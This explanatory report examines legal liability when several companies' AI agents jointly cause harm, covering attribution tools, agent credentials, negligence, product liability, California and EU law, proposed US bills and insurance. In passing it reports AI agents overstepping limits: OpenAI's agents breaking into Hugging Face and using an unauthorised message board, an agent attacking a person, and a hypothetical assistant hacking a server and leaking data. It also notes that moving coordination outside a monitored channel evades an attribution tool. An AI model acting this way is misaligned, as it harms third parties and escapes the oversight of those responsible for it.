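Audita can examine about eight possible causes in one second, and each additional cause doubles the time. At that rate, 20 causes would take more than an hour and 30 about seven weeks. It also can't detect messages sent outside its own channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, Audita missed some of the responsibility, though it never assigned anyone too much. It would also have missed messages on the unauthorised message board at OpenAI.

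In 96% of the conditions tested, Alqithami's system reduced the share of interactions that broke the rules, but the median reduction was only 11.9%. When one agent in ten was malicious, it correctly identified the most responsible agent 97% of the time. It infers influence by testing whether one agent's past behaviour helps predict another's. This can mislead when two agents react to the same news at different speeds, because the faster one will seem to influence the slower. The system can also change other agents' rewards, which suits a single operator better than a market of competing companies.

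### Whose agent was it?

These records help only if someone can connect the agent to a person or company. Scott Shambaugh knew the name of the agent that attacked him, but not who ran it. In a 2024 paper on visibility into AI agents, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, along with activity logs and real-time monitoring. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed credentials that show who authorised an agent and what it may do. These credentials build on existing standards that let people use an account on one service to log in to another.

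An identifier has to show which copy of an agent acted, as well as which company is behind it. If 1,200 copies sign with the same key, the signature shows whose agents they were but not which one acted. A valid signature also proves only that the sender had the key, so Audita has to assume that nobody has stolen one. When an agent recruits another, the second needs its own credential that refers back to the first agent, so that investigators can trace the delegation.

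The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on common standards for AI agents in early 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a concept paper about identifying and authorising agents, including how existing identity standards could apply to them and how to record their actions. This work was preparatory and set no binding rules, and NIST's standards are generally voluntary.

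### What companies and users would have to reveal

The clinic's messages contain a patient's medical details, and the pharmacy's instructions to its agent may be a trade secret. Some information can't legally go to the other side. Shekkizhar and colleagues give a law firm's privileged documents and a payment company's credentials as examples. A permanent identifier would let websites track everything a person's agent does, so a registry could instead issue changing pseudonyms and reveal the agent's owner only to a court.

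Companies could share hashes of their messages instead of the contents. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text changes the code completely. If the clinic and the pharmacy exchange hashes when a message is sent, neither can later alter its copy without the other noticing. The hash of "5 mg" alone would be easy to guess by trying every common dose, so the sender should add a long random number to the message before hashing it. The companies can keep the full text themselves and delete it when privacy law requires, but an investigator can then learn very little from the hash alone.

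Fingerprints can prove that a message is authentic, but a replay needs the actual messages, models and instructions. Companies want to keep these from competitors more than anything else. An independent investigator could run the replay under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the findings. The public would have to trust the investigator, but that is better than having to trust the company under investigation, as outsiders largely did in OpenAI's case.

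### Causes are not duties

Suppose the records are complete and show that the clinic's agent wrote 50 mg by mistake and the pharmacy's agent dispensed it without question. Correcting either agent's action would have protected the patient. These causal facts don't settle whether the pharmacy is at fault, because that depends on its duties. If it had a duty to check unusual doses, it should answer for failing to do so, but if its only duty was to dispense valid prescriptions, it did what it was supposed to do.

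Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, and the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. They also prove that no standard based only on an agent's own recorded conduct can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every harmful error, because an agent can follow every rule and still get the answer wrong. Someone has to decide what duty each party has to the patient, preferably before the agents start work.

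## Who is legally liable when several companies' agents cause harm together?

Courts usually decide what duty one party owed another only after something has gone wrong. One of the first rulings on an AI system's mistake was straightforward because there was only one company to sue.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy tickets immediately and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount retroactively, and it refused to refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

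Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave wrong or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity", a phrase that accounts of the case often misattribute to the airline. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

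Nobody had to find out why Air Canada's chatbot was wrong, and the airline never explained what kind of system it was. The airline also offered no evidence of the correct discounted fare, so the tribunal assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. The case is a weak precedent, though. In an email to colleagues titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

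### A burst pipe and three companies

Suppose company X looks after holiday flats, and its agent manages an empty one in a ski village over the winter. X's agent hires company Y's energy-saving agent and gives it the name of the nearest city. Y's agent asks company Z's weather agent for the city's forecast. Z's agent correctly predicts that the city will stay above freezing, so Y's agent turns off the heating. The village is 1,000 metres higher, and the temperature there stays at −5 °C for a week. A pipe bursts and does $100,000 of damage to the flat below, whose owner has no contract with X, Y or Z.

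Any of the three agents could have prevented the flood. X's agent could have given the full address, Y's could have left the heating on low, and Z's could have asked for the altitude. Yet each did something that would have been harmless in other circumstances.

### Who was careless?

Negligence is the neighbour's most obvious claim. According to a legislative analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025), California law would require her to prove that a company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the damage, and that she suffered a loss. She would have to prove all of this for each company she sued.

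Causation is easier to prove in this chain than among a thousand agents, because a different choice by any one of the three would have saved the pipe. The harm must also have been foreseeable, but *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a Business Times column by an executive at Singapore's government technology agency, explains that a company need only have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. X may not have known that Y's agent would call Z's, but anyone who manages flats in the mountains can foresee a frozen pipe. Z has a better defence, since it may not know what other companies' agents do with its forecasts.

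The hardest part is proving that anyone was careless. There are few settled standards for how one agent should brief or check another, so lawyers would have to argue about what a reasonable company would have done. The neighbour has seen only the water, and the messages are in three companies' records. A court can order the companies to disclose them, but she first has to know which companies to sue. Paying expert witnesses could also use up much of the $100,000.

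The column gives a harder example, in which a personal assistant has to sign its user up for a class at midnight. The server is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it to get the user's data and leaks other people's information. The columnist doubts that anyone could have predicted this. A company would find that harder to argue after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because each publicised incident makes similar ones easier to foresee.

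### Does X answer for Y?

An employer is liable for harm that employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The victim has to prove the employee's negligence, the employment relationship and the connection with the job.

Software doesn't fit this rule well. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, which treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it and not as a legal agent. X therefore can't excuse itself by saying that its program exceeded its instructions. But the neighbour may still be worse off than if a person had done the job. If an employee had carelessly given Y the wrong location, X would have to pay, however well it had trained and supervised that employee. When a program makes the mistake, the neighbour generally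 has to show that X itself was careless in choosing, testing or using the program.

Y is probably an independent contractor, and a client generally isn't liable for a contractor's negligence. But a client can be liable if it chose the contractor carelessly or kept control of the work. Here X's agent chose Y, so the dispute would be about whether X gave the agent sensible rules for choosing.

Under the employer's rule, employers are liable for acts they never authorised, and sometimes for acts they had forbidden. Srinivasan, then a law student, therefore overstates what the rule requires when arguing, in a blog post about a similar chain, that it breaks down because nobody authorised the agents' specific actions. The bigger obstacle to applying the rule is that Y is not X's employee.

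A software vendor can also be liable as its customer's agent. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue this theory, with Workday itself, rather than its hiring software, as the alleged agent.

### Which product was defective?

A product liability claim requires a defective product that caused the harm. If the defect arose in manufacturing, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. If the defect is in the design, US courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent.

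US law has not yet settled whether AI counts as a product. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead. A bill introduced by Senators Hawley and Durbin would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

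Even then, the neighbour would have to identify the defective product. A component's maker is normally liable only if the component was defective, or if the maker was substantially involved in integrating it into another product and the integration made that product defective. Z's forecast was accurate, and Z had no part in designing a heating system. Y can argue that its agent works well when given the right location. X might count as the assembler, but it never designed the combination. Srinivasan points out that component law assumes that somebody chose the components in advance, whereas here the agents assembled the product while they worked.

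### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, the neighbour would have to prove only that a company's agent caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. She would still need evidence of which companies were in the chain.

The Business Times column objects that this removes the reason to test agents, because a careful company pays as much as a careless one. That is true of any single accident, but testing can lower a company's total bill by preventing accidents. Suppose X manages 1,000 flats and would have five floods a year, costing $500,000. If $100,000 of testing prevents three of them, X pays $300,000, including the testing, and saves $200,000. The incentive is weaker when another company could prevent the harm more cheaply. If only X is liable, Z has no reason to ask about altitude unless X can recover money from Z or switch to a better weather service.

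Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, has proposed strict liability for developers and deployers. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, it would apply to serious physical injury or death linked to an AI-related cyber incident, but not to property damage alone, such as a flooded flat.

### If one company can't pay

Suppose a court finds all three companies negligent and assigns 50% of the fault to X, 30% to Y and 20% to Z, but Y is bankrupt and uninsured. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can demand the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can seek contributions from the others.

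| Rule | X pays | Z pays | The neighbour bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several; X covers Y's share | $80,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several; X and Z split Y's share in proportion to their fault | $71,429 | $28,571 | $0 |

Joint and several liability works well for chains of agents because the companies, rather than the victim, have to argue over who did what. In California it covers economic losses such as repair bills, while each defendant owes only its own share of non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. It applies only to companies that a court has found liable, so if all three took reasonable care, the neighbour still gets nothing from them.

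### The case for existing law

Ohm told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that the common law, which judges develop case by case, is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The best support for this view is that courts have never needed to find a single cause. In California, a defendant's carelessness counts as a cause if it was a substantial factor in the harm, and more than one defendant's carelessness can meet that test.

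Courts have also helped victims who couldn't prove which defendant hurt them. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't show whose gun it came from, so the California Supreme Court made both hunters liable unless one could prove his shot had missed. In Ybarra v. Spangard (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, the same court required the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain what had happened.

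Like the patient, the neighbour can't tell who caused the harm, since only the companies know what their agents did. A court could ask the companies to explain the flood, and could hold missing records against them, as the tribunal did with Air Canada's missing evidence. However, courts have been reluctant to extend these exceptions to defendants with as little in common as X, Y and Z. Both hunters had been careless, and the hospital staff were treating the same patient, whereas X, Y and Z may all have been careful, and Z has probably never heard of X.

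Ohm himself doesn't think existing law is sufficient. At the same hearing, he said agents are exposing gaps in legal protection against cyberattacks.

### Blaming the AI in California

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), on the bill that created this rule, found no case in which the defence had succeeded and described the ban as a precaution.

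Business groups worried that the bill would stop companies from presenting any evidence about an AI system. Late amendments made clear that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and show that someone else was at fault. These arguments matter in the flood case, where none of the companies needs to claim that its own agent acted autonomously. X can say that Y's agent should have left the heating on low, Y can say that X's agent gave it the wrong place, and Z can say that its forecast was right.

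Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't specify which of several companies loses the defence. On its wording, every company that developed, modified or used the AI system in question loses it, though lawyers could dispute whether X "used" Z's agent, which X never chose. Her objection that the law doesn't divide liability among these companies is stronger. She suggests, among other things, presuming that the developer of the agent that coordinated the work is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The neighbour could then start with a claim against X, the company she is most likely to be able to identify.

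### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act mainly tries to prevent harm. It divides duties between a system's "provider", usually its developer, and its deployer. For systems it classes as high-risk, the duties most relevant to accountability are:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority |
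| Logs | Make the system record events automatically, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to The National Law Review. High-risk systems already in use by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

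The agents in the flood case would probably not count as high-risk, so none of the companies would have these logging duties. A chain of hiring agents would count as high-risk, but the companies would only have to keep the logs for six months unless another law required longer. Someone who discovers a year later that a hiring system treated them unfairly might find that the logs are gone.

The act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of its AI tools and components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. A provider probably could not comply if its agent chose a supplier seconds before using it, unless the agents can make such agreements themselves.

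For some systems built on general-purpose models, the Omnibus lets the European Commission's AI Office demand access and explanations, and order companies to keep data. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, but the AI Office's fines go into the EU budget and don't compensate victims.

Compensation is the purpose of the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but several rules would help the neighbour:

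- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the victim shows that they are likely. The company can rebut this.
- In judging whether a product is defective, courts consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.
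- If several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable.

The third rule fits the flood case especially well. Y could foresee that other companies' agents would sometimes send its agent imprecise locations, so a court could find Y's agent defective for acting on one without checking the location.

Z might avoid liability because it supplied a forecast, and the directive doesn't treat information as a product. A continuous data feed can count as part of a product, as traffic data does in a satellite navigation system, but only if the product's manufacturer supplied it or agreed to its use. Y may say that it didn't agree because its agent chose Z's agent by itself, and this could also help Z avoid liability. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so someone unfairly refused a loan by a chain of agents could not claim under it.

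The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Victims who can't use the product liability rules therefore depend on national negligence law.

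### When the harm is a hack

Criminal law adds the problem of intent. US hacking laws generally require someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly, and the company behind an agent may not have known about the break-in. One approach is to consider the programmer's state of mind, as the court did in Quoine v B2C2, a Singapore contract dispute over a trading program that sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. That made sense because the program did only what its programmer had told it to do, but the approach is less useful for an agent that finds its own way to complete a task.

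Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make those who knowingly run an agent liable if it recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop them.

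OpenAI would have had trouble denying such knowledge in the Hugging Face case, since it was testing its models' hacking ability at the time. The argument would have been about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill would not help the neighbour, because no agent in the flood case hacked anything. If Z's agent had stolen its forecast from another company's server, the bill could apply to Z, but probably not to X, which didn't know that Z's agent was involved.

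Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act deals with delegation more directly. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that he introduced it on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, the June draft would stop providers of agents that act for users from handing authority to other agents without the user's specific consent. Providers would also have to keep records that the user could review. The consent rule would prevent some unwanted chains of delegation if users check the requests before approving them.

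### Singapore's guidance and medieval dogs

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises companies to limit what agents can do and access, choose when a person must approve an action, test agents before and during use, and inform and train users. A court could treat such guidance as evidence of what a careful company does, which would help fill the gap in the neighbour's negligence claim.

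A working group of lawyers and technologists convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority then published a discussion paper on liability in May 2026. The Business Times column, which draws on this work, lists the companies that may be involved in building or running one agent: the model developer, the toolmakers, the platform provider, the cloud host and the business that deployed it. Each controls only part of what happens. The columnist expects the legal questions to stay unsettled for some time and advises companies to make sure they can show they acted as a sensible business would have.

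Harvard researchers Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain have looked for a model of liability in medieval English animal law. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how they classify AI systems by risk and by whether someone can answer for them.

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | "Pomeranian": a city's advice chatbot | "Fox": an open-source model that thousands of people have modified |
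| High risk | "Pit bull": software that prioritises emergency patients | "Wolf": agents that earn money and create more agents without human control |

Owners would be liable for harm by "Pomeranian" and "pit bull" agents. High-risk agents would carry digital "dog tags" identifying their owners and permissions, and regulation would keep ownerless ones away from anything dangerous. For harm by "wolf" agents, Weinstock suggests treating the agent somewhat like a corporation and paying victims from industry insurance pools or government funds.

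This scheme classifies agents one at a time, so it would treat all three agents in the flood case as Pomeranians, even though they wrecked a flat together. Animal law does address joint harm. In Arneil v Paterson (1931), two dogs with different owners attacked a flock of sheep together, and the House of Lords held each owner liable for all the damage. The farmer did not have to prove which dog had bitten which sheep.

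### What contracts and insurance change

Contracts determine which company ends up paying, but they can't take away the neighbour's claim, because she didn't sign any. According to Dickinson Wright, one major AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees. If X paid Y $600 a year under such a cap, X could pay the neighbour $100,000 and recover only $600 from Y.

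X might never have read those terms. Under a uniform law that nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form binding contracts even if no person reviews the terms. If X's agent clicked "I agree" when it hired Y's agent, X has probably accepted the cap. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a company can't use a contract to escape its liability to victims, but companies can still shift the cost among themselves.

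In practice, the neighbour's home insurance would probably pay for the repairs first. Her insurer could then take over her claim and sue the companies, with more money and expertise than she has. X's general liability policy would typically cover damage to other people's property. Professional liability policies cover clients' financial losses from bad service, and cyber policies cover costs from events such as data breaches. Insurers generally don't pay criminal penalties or cover deliberate wrongdoing.

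X would need to check its insurance policy for AI exclusions. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Some insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI failures.

Insurers are cautious partly because many customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 flats, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a flood costing $100,000. It expects ten floods a year, costing $1 million in total, and if the floods are independent, it will see more than 20 in only about one year in 600. If instead one agent controls the heating in every flat, and each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a fault that floods them all, the average cost is still $1 million a year, but a year with the fault costs $1 billion. To set a sensible premium, the insurer would need to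 know which customers' agents share a model or call the same weather service, and the customers may not know this.
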